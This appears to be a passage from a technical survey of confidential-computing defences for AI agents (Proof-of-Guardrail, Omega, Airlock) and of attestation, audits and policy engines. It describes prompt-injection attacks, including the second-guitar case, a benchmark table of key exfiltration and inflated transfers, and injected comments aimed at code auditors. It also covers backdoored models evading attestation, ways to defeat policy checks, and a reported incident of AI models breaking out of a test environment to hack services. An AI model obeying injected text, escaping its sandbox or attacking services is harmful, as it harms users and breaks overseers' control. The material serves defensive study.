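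Excluding private code is also not enough if the measured software includes a tool for running shell commands, because a plain-text prompt can instruct the model to use it. Reviewers therefore have to examine every tool that the wrapper offers the agent, much as Sailer and colleagues checked kernels for modem support. A system relies less on this review if it puts the agent and the policy engine in separate confidential virtual machines.

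### Models outside the enclave

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 both ran on external servers in these experiments. The wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The measurement covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on its verdict, but not the model. If the service had substituted a model that approved everything, the measurement $m$ would have stayed the same.

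The team suggests certificate pinning, in which the wrapper accepts only a particular certificate from the server. This can establish which service answered, but not which model it ran, and the team leaves users to decide whether to trust the service. For GPT-5.1, uncertainty about which model ran is tolerable as far as the guardrail is concerned, because the guardrail checks that model's output anyway. The uncertainty is a much larger problem when the guardrail model itself is external, because the promised safety check depends on that model's verdict.

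Hosting the guardrail model inside an attested environment would close the gap. *VET Your Agent* (2025) judges TEEs well suited to agents that run open models locally, but not to agents that depend on a large provider's API, because the provider would have to change its serving systems. Llama Guard 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters, so a developer can host it without a provider's help. Suitable hardware exists. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in its confidential mode, and they note that many such workloads slow down very little. But a graphics processor would raise the cost well above \$0.192 an hour.

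### Auditing code that outsiders cannot read

Breckenridge and colleagues also use their system in a way that bears on the ban on private code, running a model in a TEE to inspect the code and publish only a verdict. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) had already proposed such an auditor in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, and described what it offers as a "soft guarantee".

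In Breckenridge and colleagues' version, the developer sends the code to the auditing TEE, where a model examines it under a published prompt. The TEE returns

$$(\text{audit verdict},\ H(\text{code}),\ \text{attestation})$$

and the developer can show this to anyone. When a user later connects to the service, the service's own quote reports the hash of the code it is running, and the user accepts the verdict only if the two hashes match. A bill-payment company could use this to support a claim that its software deletes card numbers, without publishing the software. In a small demonstration, the auditor examined a toy web server and flagged a password-like API key written into the code and a database injection flaw. The researchers left attacks on such audits to future work.

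*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to AI models. A TEE runs a set of tests on a model and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the tests. The environment that later serves the model loads it only if its hash matches. The proof-of-guardrail team considers its approach more flexible, because a developer can adopt an already tested guardrail without repeating a full audit.

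Matching hashes is harder for compiled software, because the auditor reads source code while the processor measures the compiled program. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, links the source to the program with two certificates. One TEE builds the program and certifies that source code with hash $h_S$ produced a program with measurement $m_B$. Another audits the source and certifies that code with hash $h_S$ received a certain verdict. The verifier checks that $h_S$ is the same in both certificates, that both refer to the same build settings, and that $m_B$ equals the measurement of the program now running. The building and auditing software must be open to inspection, but the audited code stays private. Imamura's prototype implements only part of this chain. It ran Bandit, a conventional security scanner for Python, in an SGX enclave and produced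 a quote for the result.

Imamura also points out that a developer can commission many audits and show only the favourable ones. A bank should therefore specify the audit it requires, including the tool and its settings, before the contractor runs it.

When the auditor is a language model, even a fixed audit may give different answers on different runs. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) had a model-based auditor answer questions about the code behind 21 computer science papers. The auditor could reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so 40 questions could reveal at most $40 \times \log_2 4 = 80$ bits about the private code. A second model chose the questions and drew the conclusions. When Rowstron deliberately paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system concluded every time that the code did not implement the paper.

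Three further questions concerned the code alone, including whether its cryptography was correct. The code was the same in the run with the right papers and the run with the wrong ones, but 18 of the 63 conclusions on these questions changed. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases. A contractor allowed to repeat an audit could exploit this inconsistency by stopping at the first favourable verdict.

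These tests used an emulated TEE and sent material from the code to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a remote model. Rowstron's design can also run a small model inside the TEE, which keeps the code private but audits less well. Confidential GPUs like the one Breckenridge and colleagues used make larger local models possible, so this trade-off is becoming less severe.

A developer can also attack the auditor with prompt injection, for example through a code comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text from an auditor that has to read the files. The design instead fixes every file's hash before the audit and has both sides sign a record of what the auditor read, so that an attack leaves evidence. This evidence may deter a contractor whom the bank can sue, but it would hardly deter an anonymous developer on Telegram. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen,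 Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how reliably these audits can judge code written to pass them while hiding a backdoor.

Proof-of-guardrail would need a small change to use such a verdict, because its quotes do not identify the private agent. The wrapper could hash the agent on loading it and put that hash into each quote, using

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r, H(A))$$

The developer would publish $H(A)$ alongside the audit, so users could confirm that the audited agent produced the response. An auditor would have a good chance of noticing the finance assistant's instruction to exaggerate, since it is written in plain English, but malicious code is easier to disguise. If the contractor's private invoice reader ran in the same enclave as the payment check, a single backdoor that the auditor missed could let the reader bypass the check and obtain valid quotes for payments that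 broke the bank's rules.

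## Omega: agents and policy engine inside one confidential virtual machine

One way to keep the private invoice reader away from the payment check is to run each in its own confidential virtual machine. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) examined the overhead of this approach for a cloud that hosts thousands of agents and judged it impractical. Their system, Omega, puts many agents and their policy engine in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them using a feature of AMD's processors.

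### Why not one virtual machine per agent

On the team's server, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, while an ordinary one took 6.5. The delay matters little for an agent that runs for weeks, but an agent that starts up to handle one invoice might spend longer booting than working. Each virtual machine also keeps a complete operating system in memory, and AMD's SEV-SNP supports only about 500 such machines per server.

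Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using 12 hours of request times from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With a confidential virtual machine for every agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers. One request in 100 waited more than 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long as with containers.

Agents that work together communicate more slowly when they run in separate virtual machines. Forough and colleagues note that SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so two machines cannot share protected memory and have to encrypt their messages and copy them through an unprotected buffer. Agents inside one machine can share memory directly, which made messages between them three to seven times faster in Omega.

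### Four levels inside one machine

By default, a confidential virtual machine keeps the host out but does little to protect the programs inside it from one another. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* describes how SEV-SNP can add this protection with four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. The processor keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory. Software at level 0 can restrict the other levels' access, and they cannot lift the restriction.

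Omega uses three of the levels:

- Level 0 holds the monitor, a small program that sets up the other levels and provides a virtual TPM. It builds on COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source project.
- Level 1 holds the platform, a Linux system that controls storage, the network and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and contains the policy engine.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the service that runs the language model.

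The contractor's invoice reader would run at level 2 and the payment check at level 1. If the reader came with a hostile script, the processor would stop the script from reading or changing the policy engine's memory, a protection that *Proof-of-Guardrail* lacks.

Agents also have no network connection of their own. Omega aims for complete mediation by requiring them to go through the orchestrator, which applies the policy, to reach a tool or another agent. For example, an invoice agent could use a web browser only if someone supplied it as a tool and the policy permitted its use.

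Four levels are too few to give each of several hundred agents its own. Omega therefore separates agents with page tables, which operating systems ordinarily use to give each program its own memory. The platform manages these tables, so a bug in the platform could expose one customer's agent to another's.

Omega's trusted platform is also large. Hacher, the same research group's earlier system for short cloud functions, runs Linux with less privilege than the functions, so a compromised kernel cannot read them. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.1 million lines of trusted code in Hacher and 4.8 million in a normal confidential virtual machine, including 3.2 million in the guest kernel. *The Road to Trust* (2024) likewise gives the guest operating system less privilege than the enclaves. Omega returns Linux to the trusted code and adds an orchestrator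 written in Python. A bank reviewing all the code that could interfere with the payment check would have to include both.

### Differential attestation

A verifier needs evidence about the platform, GPU, model, agent, policy and task. Hashing all of this for every task would take too long, so Omega hashes the rarely changing parts once, stores the results, and measures only the new material each time. Both Omega and Hacher call this differential attestation.

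It starts with the platform:

1. The processor measures the monitor when the virtual machine launches.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. The virtual TPM records a hash of each, and the boot continues only if the hashes match reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform obtains a quote from the GPU, an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode, and checks its identity and firmware version. It then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which rejects requests from anywhere else, including the host.
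4. The user sends a nonce $n$. The platform creates a public key $K$ for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can agree on a secret key over a public network.
5. The platform requests a quote from AMD's security processor, with this data inside:

$$\big(n,\ H(\text{GPU quote}),\ H(K)\big)$$

6. The user checks the processor's quote, the GPU's quote and the virtual TPM's measurements, then sends a public key in return. Both sides can now calculate the same secret key, which encrypts all the user's later requests.

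The reference values in step 2 are part of the monitor, so nobody can change them without also changing the monitor's measurement. In step 5, the hash of the GPU's quote prevents the host from substituting a genuine quote from another GPU, and the hash of $K$ prevents an attacker on the network from forwarding the real quote with a different key and reading everything the user sends afterwards.

When the user submits a task, it comes with the user's policy and a new nonce $n'$. At the end Omega returns the result with a report that covers

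$$\underbrace{H(\text{agent}),\ H(\text{model}),\ H(\text{agent policy})}_{\text{stored}},\quad \underbrace{H(\text{input}),\ H(\text{user policy}),\ H(\text{result}),\ n'}_{\text{new for each task}}$$

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. The first task therefore needs nearly 26 seconds of attestation, while each later task needs only the 0.2 seconds for its input and output. An agent processing 200 invoices a day would spend about a minute on attestation, compared with almost an hour and a half if it repeated every step for each invoice.

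The bank would still have a timing problem, because the agent calls the payment tool during the task and the report arrives only after the task ends. At the time of the call, the bank could have the platform's quote but no report on this payment. It could hold the money until the report arrived, or release its payment credential only to an attested platform and rely on the policy engine from then on.

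The bank also needs a signature that the contractor cannot produce. In Hacher, the private key that signs each report comes from the company that supplies the function, which is reasonable because Sabanic and colleagues assume that users trust that company. For the bank, the signing key would have to be generated inside the platform and stay there, with its public key included in the hardware quote. Forough and colleagues add that Omega does not fully solve freshness or the problem of tracing results through long chains of delegation between agents.

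### What the protocol proof covers

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that can prove that no attack on a protocol exists under stated assumptions. Their main result on tasks includes this property:

$$\text{AttD}(U,r,d,c_G)\,@\,t_i \,\wedge\, \text{Req}(r,c_{\text{app}})\,@\,t_j \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t_k < t_i:\ \text{Exe}(d,r,c_G,c_{\text{app}})\,@\,t_k$$

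Suppose a user $U$ has verified a report and accepted $d$ as the result of request $r$, which calls for a configuration $c_{\text{app}}$ (a particular application, model, data and agent policy). The team proved that a genuine Omega platform with configuration $c_G$ must then have computed $d$ from $r$ earlier, using $c_{\text{app}}$. They also proved that the attacker learns neither $r$ nor $d$.

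The attacker in this proof can read, change and drop any message on the network. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation work correctly, and that Omega has a secure channel to the registry from which it fetches agents and models. The team modelled platform attestation and task execution separately.

The Tamarin proof does not cover the policy engine's code. "Exe" is a label the researchers attached to one protocol step, and the proof assumes that the software does what the label stands for. The theorem would still hold if the orchestrator misread "12.500".

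A similar analysis of Hacher did find a weakness. Hacher's users encrypt requests with a function's long-term public key, so anyone who later obtained the private key could decrypt every request they had recorded. Omega's users instead agree on a new key with the platform.

### Writing and checking a policy

Omega doesn't restrict what an agent asks its language model, since a plan has no effect until the agent acts on it. It checks tool calls, which use the Model Context Protocol, and messages to other agents, which use a protocol called Agent2Agent. A policy combines simple conditions on these messages. The two rules for the invoice agent might look like this:

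```
p :- endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("pay")
     ∧ isInList(argVal("account"), approved_payees)
     ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000)
```

Here `le` stands for "less than or equal to". A compiler checks the syntax and translates the policy into Rego, the language of the Kata policies in Confidential Containers. When the agent calls a tool, the policy engine extracts the relevant fields from the message and evaluates the Rego rules. If every condition holds, the engine forwards the call. Otherwise it returns an error to the agent, which can try something else. Omega refuses calls to any tool that the policy does not mention.

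The agent's provider writes a policy with blanks for values that differ between users, and each user fills them in with a second policy. The 5,000-euro limit could be in the provider's policy and the payee list in the user's. The report for each task includes a separate hash of each policy, so adding a supplier would change only the user's hash. If the contractor fills in the blanks, the bank has to check the user's policy as carefully as the provider's.

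The compiler is also part of the trusted computing base. If it mistranslated a rule, the engine would enforce one different from what the bank had read, and the hashes would still match.

### The second guitar

One of the team's attacks shows why a policy engine sometimes needs a record of earlier calls. A user asks an agent to buy a guitar. The attacker plants a claim in the agent's context that guitars must always come in pairs, and the agent places a second order. Both orders go to an approved shop through a permitted tool, so a policy engine that checks each call in isolation would allow both.

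Omega's policy adds a limit on the number of calls:

```
le(numCalls("buy_item"), 1)
```

On the first order, the count is 1, so the condition holds and the engine forwards the call. On the second, the count is 2, so the agent gets an error. This works only if the engine includes the call being checked in the count. If it counted only completed calls, the count would be 1 on the second order and the engine would let it through.

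The policy that Bodea and colleagues printed counts calls to "but_item", a tool that doesn't exist, so the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply. In their tests, every second purchase was blocked, which suggests the typing error is in the paper, not the software. But a contractor could easily make the same mistake in a live policy. A compiler that checked only syntax would accept it, and the policy's hash would match the reference value held by whoever had approved it.

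Even with a limit on calls, an injected instruction could make the agent order two guitars in one call if the shop's tool accepts a quantity, so the policy would have to restrict that argument too. The invoice policy has no limit on the daily total, and a limit on calls could only partly provide one, because Omega's language can cap the number of payments but none of its listed conditions adds up amounts from several calls.

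### Attacks on the prototype

Bodea and colleagues built a prototype on SEV-SNP and an H100, but the version they tested had neither the privilege-level isolation nor the trusted boot. Their tests therefore show how well the policy engine evaluates tool calls, but not whether an agent could break out of level 2 and disable the engine.

The team adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. The team wrote five attacks, each with 20 user requests and a planted instruction, and ran them ten times with OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B. They used mock tools that reported any misuse, because the benchmark's usual method of using a language model to judge whether an attack had worked proved unreliable.

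| Attack | What the planted text asks for | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the user's secret keys to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Multiple tool invocation | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Resource access violation | Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Execution flow disruption | Add 1,000 dollars to a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

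The zeros follow fairly directly from the experiment's design. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a forbidden tool or passed a forbidden argument, and the researchers had written each policy to forbid exactly those actions. Someone writing a policy for a real agent does not know the attack in advance and may permit some injected actions, as Yu and colleagues' banking gate did.

The result for the last attack also depends on the user. The user asks for a transfer of 125 dollars, the planted text raises the amount by 1,000 dollars, and the policy makes the agent ask for confirmation. A user who clicks "yes" without reading the amount loses the money. An invoice agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, and its 5,000-euro limit would not catch the change either.

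Blocking an attack does not ensure that the user's task gets done. Without an attack, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests. Planted text reduced this to 71.2%, and the policy brought it back up to 81% because the error messages led the model to try again. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 76% to 18.3% and recovered only to 27.3% with the policy. An attacker who only wanted to stop a supplier from being paid would often succeed against such an agent. The team did not measure how often the policies interfered when there was no attack, though Yu and colleagues found that their own gate did.

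Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds. A call to the language model took 1.67 seconds, so the check added less than 2.5%.

### Speed, and the cost of the missing parts

The team measured overall speed on WebArena, a set of 811 tasks on realistic websites such as shops and forums, leaving out two sites that gave technical trouble. An Omega agent started in about a tenth of a second. Each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential virtual machines, but on average 7% more than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than with containers. These figures exclude the time for hashing. The ordinary virtual machines and containers also had an advantage because their GPU ran with its confidential mode off. The first word of an answer took 31 milliseconds to appear in Omega and 23 in an ordinary virtual machine.

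Omega's advantage in memory was larger. When idle agents ran in parallel, Omega needed less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential virtual machines did.

To allow for the missing isolation, Bodea and colleagues measured how long the processor takes to switch between privilege levels and back, which was about 0.01 milliseconds. An agent calls the platform three times when it starts and twice per turn, and the team counted two switches per call. A task of ten turns would then need

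$$2 \times (3 + 2 \times 10) = 46$$

switches, or about half a millisecond. The team put the total overhead at between 0.005% and 0.03%.

That estimate covers only the switches. In Hacher, which does enforce the privilege levels, Sabanic and colleagues found larger delays from moving data and preparing memory. Copying 112 megabytes of output between levels took about 122 milliseconds, and preparing memory for use took 6 milliseconds per megabyte. Hacher could prepare memory in advance, but setting aside 16 gigabytes added 238 seconds to its startup. An invoice of a few kilobytes would take negligible time to copy, so these delays would mainly affect agents that handle images or large files. Omega's estimate also leaves out trusted boot.

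The lack of these levels would also weaken attestation. Speakers at KVM Forum, a conference on Linux's virtualisation software, explained that without them the guest operating system could tamper with the virtual TPM. A compromised platform could then erase the evidence of the compromise.

Bodea and colleagues do not explain why they left the isolation out. Linux's standard virtualisation software did not support the levels in 2024, and Hacher relied on a modified kernel. In June 2026, Rödel's *KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support* proposed 60 changes that would let a Linux guest run at level 2 beneath COCONUT-SVSM. Developers were still debating the design in July, when Bottomley (2026) questioned how it should handle separate address spaces.

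### After the measurement

Even a complete Omega would not defend against a component that is compromised after the system validates it. Bodea and colleagues "assume it behaves according to its attested measurement" from then on, a strong assumption that is more reasonable for some components than for others.

Attestation is weakest for the language model, which followed the planted instruction in about 98% of the attack tests while its hash stayed the same. Omega can tolerate this because the policy engine checks what the model proposes.

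Bodea and colleagues also list model attestation as their defence against a model with a hidden backdoor. Forough and colleagues note that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will still attest correctly, because its hash matches the expected one. Attesting tool servers, as the ACLE-MCP system does, has the same limitation. A server can run exactly the expected code and still return a web page that contains an injected instruction.

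The assumption matters most for the orchestrator, because nothing else checks its decisions. The hardware protects it from the host, but it has to read agents' messages, which an attacker may have influenced. If a malformed tool call exploited a bug in the code that reads it, the attacker could switch off the payment check in memory. Omega would keep issuing reports with the hashes stored before the attack, and those reports would look valid to the bank.

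Restarting the machine every night would remove this kind of intruder, but would require a fresh round of attestation. Omega encrypts an agent's long-term memory and numbers each entry with a counter that only goes up, so the host can neither alter the memory nor replace it with an older copy. But an agent that has read an injected instruction can save it to this memory, where it would survive the restart. Hacher carries less over between users because it recreates a function's environment whenever a request comes from a different user.

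Packing agents together also lets a single bug do more damage. If 200 companies' invoice agents share one orchestrator, a bug in it could expose the payments of all 200. A policy engine in a separate confidential virtual machine, as in a system called Airlock, would not share memory with the agents or the Linux platform that runs them. But it would still have to read their messages, and each message would again have to cross between two virtual machines.

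## Airlock: agent and policy engine in separate confidential virtual machines

An attacker who steers the invoice agent, or a capable agent acting on its own, may find a bug that gives control of the agent's virtual machine, including the kernel. File permissions, firewall rules and process isolation inside that machine then stop working, because the kernel enforces them. In July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

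*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent controls its own kernel and examines which protections would still hold. The system, built at Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs the policy engine in its own confidential virtual machine.

### Three places for the policy engine

Many systems run the policy engine on the host. In one setup NVIDIA documents, a host process holds the credentials and checks outgoing traffic, while the agent runs in a container. A container shares the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel bug can reach the engine too. An agent in a virtual machine would also have to break out of that machine, but Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping from both containers and virtual machines. The host's operator can also change the engine at any time, so this placement is unsuitable for a bank that doesn't trust the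 contractor.

When the policy engine and the agent share one confidential virtual machine, the operator can't access either, but an agent that takes over the kernel can rewrite the engine's memory. *Proof-of-Guardrail* has this weakness, and so did Omega's prototype, which lacked the planned privilege levels.

Airlock runs the policy engine in its own confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the host and from the agent's machine. An attacker who takes over either one still can't access the engine's memory. That would require a bug in the engine's machine, the firmware or the processor.

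### How Airlock divides OpenShell

Airlock adapts OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under access policies. OpenShell has four main parts:

- Users create agents, set policies and store credentials through the gateway.
- The supervisor compares the agent's outgoing connections with the network policy, opens the permitted ones and inserts credentials.
- The sandbox is a container that holds the agent and a small process called the broker. The broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and limits which files it can open.
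- The compute driver sets up the sandbox and its supervisor, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an older version in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox with the agent. OpenShell now puts the two in separate containers by default, but containers on one machine share a kernel.

Airlock puts the gateway, supervisor and compute driver in one confidential virtual machine, the Airlock machine. It puts the sandbox and a small launcher in another, the workload machine. The launcher creates the container when the compute driver sends a request. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw can run unmodified in the workload machine.

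The workload machine uses a virtual socket device for network traffic and a virtual file-system device for storage. Both lead to the Airlock machine, and the workload machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. An agent with full control of the workload machine can send anything through these devices, but it has no other ordinary way to communicate outside the machine.

### A payment request

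When the invoice agent calls the bank's payment service, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent takes the bank's access key from its environment and puts it in the request. The key is a placeholder, which the bank would reject.
2. The broker intercepts the network call and forwards it through the socket device.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of HTTP request with the network policy.
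4. The ledger, a logging service on the Airlock machine, stores a record of the connection outside the machine. An encrypted web connection opens only after this.
5. The supervisor confirms that the key may go to this destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request through the Airlock machine's own network card.

The checks in steps 3 and 5 are separate. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, permission to reach an address does not include permission to use a credential there. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to look up exchange rates on another website. If it followed an injected instruction to send the bank's key to that site, the supervisor would reject the request with an error, and the site would not receive even the placeholder. OpenShell also refuses to forward placeholders that are malformed, unknown or expired.

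An attacker who controls the workload machine can replace the broker and invent requests, but the supervisor treats everything from that machine as untrusted and still performs both checks. The supervisor opens the connection to the broker itself and accepts no incoming connections from the workload machine.

An agent that reached the Internet by another route would have only placeholders. But the real key can still leak through a response. If the bank's server repeats the request's headers in an error message, the agent may read the key there, because OpenShell, according to NVIDIA, does not rewrite responses. To reduce this risk, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials based on public-key cryptography, or tokens tied to a particular client.

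The network policy would not enforce the 5,000-euro limit. It covers only destinations and types of request, so a payment of 500,000 euros to a fraudster would look like any other request to the bank. NVIDIA describes a supervisor that can also allow reads and block writes through the same service, but the payment tool needs write access to make payments. The contractor would need to add a check of the amount and payee on the Airlock machine. Abdollahi and colleagues consider policies on tool calls compatible with their design, but their prototype enforces only network and file policies.

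### A file write

Say the agent saves a monthly summary in a folder called `reports`. The broker has already used Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to limit which paths the agent can open. If Landlock permits the path, the workload machine's kernel sends a file-open request through the file-system device.

On the Airlock machine, a file policy engine checks the request against a list of rules, each granting read or write access to a path and everything beneath it. Some rules come with Airlock and apply from boot, and the supervisor adds the user's policy when it creates the sandbox. A request must satisfy every set of rules that applies to its sender, so the added policy can only narrow the agent's access. If no rule covers the sender, the engine refuses the request.

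After approval, the Airlock machine opens the file without following links out of the directory it shares with the workload machine. The simpler path check in Leong's test failed on such links. The engine fixes the access rights when the file is opened, so later writes to the open file do not need a new decision. The workload machine's kernel usually collects several writes in memory and sends them together, which reduces communication between the machines.

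Landlock stops protecting files once an attacker controls the workload machine's kernel. The file policy engine still checks requests, but it chooses which rules to apply based on a user number that the same kernel fills in. Abdollahi and colleagues describe these numbers as claims. A compromised kernel could presumably label the agent's request as coming from an administrator's process, and the engine would then apply the administrator's rules instead of the user's policy. It would be safer to keep the payee list on the Airlock machine, outside the shared directory, where no request from the workload machine can reach it.

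### Pairing the two machines

All of this depends on the workload machine having no connection to the host. An ordinary quote identifies the software in one virtual machine but doesn't show what that machine shares memory with, so the contractor could show the bank a genuine quote from an Airlock machine while running the agent somewhere else.

Airlock solves this problem in firmware. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the counterpart of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. In CCA, a small firmware program called the Realm Management Monitor controls the confidential machines' memory and produces their quotes. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, extended this program with a system called MICA, which checks and attests the connections between machines. Airlock uses MICA as follows:

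1. The host starts both machines, and the firmware measures each one's initial state, including the kernel and its startup options.
2. Each machine gives the firmware a pairing policy. The policy contains the other machine's expected measurement, describes the memory they will share and bars the workload machine from sharing memory with the host.
3. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the expected measurements match the real ones.
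4. The firmware makes the shared memory available to these two machines and no others. It also removes any memory that the workload machine was sharing with the host and refuses to create more.
5. The firmware adds a hash of the accepted policy to a register that appears in the machine's later quotes.

Nobody can change a pairing policy after the firmware accepts it. The bank can then use the Airlock machine's quote to check that machine's software, the workload machine's identity, and the restrictions on memory sharing.

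A machine runs without MICA's restrictions until it submits a policy, because it needs the host's help to boot. The bank should therefore release its payment key only after finding the accepted policy in a quote. If the policies conflict, MICA shuts down the machine that submitted the later one.

The two machines also have to notify each other when a message is waiting in the shared memory. The host normally delivers such notifications, which would let it forge or suppress them. In Airlock, the firmware delivers them directly, and the pairing policies specify which ones each machine may send. A notification and its reply also took less time, 9.9 microseconds compared with 38.5 through the host.

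The agent's code doesn't have to be part of either initial measurement, because it arrives in a container after the workload machine has started and Airlock is designed for code that may be hostile. The contractor can therefore update its prompts and invoice reader without giving the bank a new reference value. It can also keep them private, whereas *Proof-of-Guardrail* had to exclude private programs.

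### One policy at boot, the other at runtime

The workload machine receives its pairing policy at boot, as a kernel startup option, while the Airlock machine receives its policy later, from the user. Abdollahi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Al Sadi and colleagues measure policies separately from a machine's initial state to avoid a circular dependency, and the same problem would arise here.

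Let $M_W$ and $M_A$ be the initial measurements of the workload and Airlock machines, and $P_W$ and $P_A$ their pairing policies. If both policies were startup options, the measurements would be

$$M_W = H(\text{kernel}_W,\ P_W(M_A)), \qquad M_A = H(\text{kernel}_A,\ P_A(M_W))$$

Calculating $M_W$ requires $M_A$, and calculating $M_A$ requires $M_W$. With a secure hash function, nobody could find two values that satisfy both equations.

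Leaving $P_A$ out of the Airlock machine's initial state removes the circular dependency. The developer can calculate $M_A$ first and write it into $P_W$. This determines $M_W$, which goes into $P_A$, and the user supplies $P_A$ once the Airlock machine is running. The verifier can still check $P_A$ because the firmware adds its hash to the quote in step 5.

The workload machine's policy remains part of $M_W$. If the contractor started that machine with a more permissive policy, its measurement would no longer match the value in $P_A$, so the firmware would refuse the pairing. The drawback is that an update to the Airlock machine, such as a new kernel, changes $M_A$, which changes $P_W$ and $M_W$, so the verifier needs new reference values for both machines.

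### From the quote to a record of actions

The quote covers the pairing policies but not the network and file policies that restrict the agent. NVIDIA notes that OpenShell's network policy can change while an agent is running, and a measurement taken earlier would miss the change. Airlock instead records each policy's hash in its ledger when the supervisor or the file policy engine loads the policy. The ledger also records file decisions, connections the sandbox opens, and traffic leaving the Airlock machine. It uses its own record format, not a general one such as TRACE.

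Each record contains a hash of the previous one:

$$r_i = (i,\ \text{event}_i,\ H(r_{i-1}))$$

Changing or removing an old record therefore breaks every later link. But an attacker who controlled the Airlock machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the ledger also sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. By default, the Airlock ledger sends an entry every two seconds when there is something to report. Each entry contains a single hash calculated from all the records from that period and as many of those records as fit in 8 kilobytes. When the agent is idle, the Airlock ledger writes a short record every ten seconds so a verifier can distinguish an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped.

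Microsoft's service accepts entries only from the holder of a registered signing key, $K$. This shows which key wrote an entry but not which software was using the key. The Airlock machine therefore obtains a quote at boot that contains a hash of $K$'s certificate and a hash of an identifier for that boot, and the ledger makes this quote the first record in its chain. A bank investigating a disputed payment would follow the evidence in this order:

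1. It checks the quote's signature, the Airlock machine's measurements and the pairing policy.
2. It confirms that $K$ wrote the ledger's entries and that they carry the same boot identifier as the quote.
3. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the entries in Microsoft's service.
4. It looks up which network and file policies were in force when the agent connected to the bank.

Without the boot identifier, a quote from one startup could appear to attest to records from another. However, the quote is generated at startup, and recent entries prove only that someone is still using $K$, so the bank would have to request a new quote for a live payment.

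The records are also less detailed than the bank might want. For encrypted traffic, they cover connections but not the contents of requests, so ten payments made through one open connection could leave a single record with no amounts or account numbers. A payment check on the Airlock machine could add its own records, but someone would have to build it.

### After the Airlock machine is compromised

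The workload machine has no access to the ledger, so an attacker who takes it over cannot alter the records. If the attacker then takes over the Airlock machine, they gain the real credentials, the signing key and control of the policy checks. From then on, they can approve any action and write false records under $K$.

The attacker still cannot rewrite entries already in Microsoft's service. If someone alters the local copies of old records, their hashes no longer match, and if someone deletes the copies, the entries still show how many records existed and contain those that fit within the 8-kilobyte limit. Records from the last few seconds may not have reached the service yet, so records of recent file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests can be lost. Airlock doesn't open a new encrypted connection until the service has stored its record, so those records can't be lost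 this way.

A bank could therefore use the ledger to reconstruct events before the attack, if it knew when the attack happened. The ledger may not help the bank work this out, because false entries written with the genuine key look like true ones.

Such an attack would start with a bug in software that reads the workload machine's messages. The Airlock machine runs a full Linux kernel, the OpenShell supervisor and several new services, all part of the trusted computing base. By default, its kernel processes the socket device's data directly because this was faster than using an ordinary process. A bug in that kernel code could immediately give the attacker control of the whole Airlock machine.

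### Speed on an emulated processor

No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock, so they measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board that lacks CCA's hardware protections and emulates them in software. The results are approximate, and they provide no evidence that the hardware isolation would withstand an attack. The published experiments did not include attacks by a hostile agent, so the case for Airlock's security is based on an analysis of its design.

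The team ran OpenClaw with GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for personal agents, and repeated each task six times. The comparison system ran all of OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine. Local processing in the table excludes time spent waiting for the language model or for remote tools such as web search.

| Tasks | Total time, one machine | Total time, Airlock | Local processing, one machine | Local processing, Airlock |
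|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-heavy | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | 15.3 s | 16.5 s |
| Memory-heavy | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | 14.7 s | 19.6 s |
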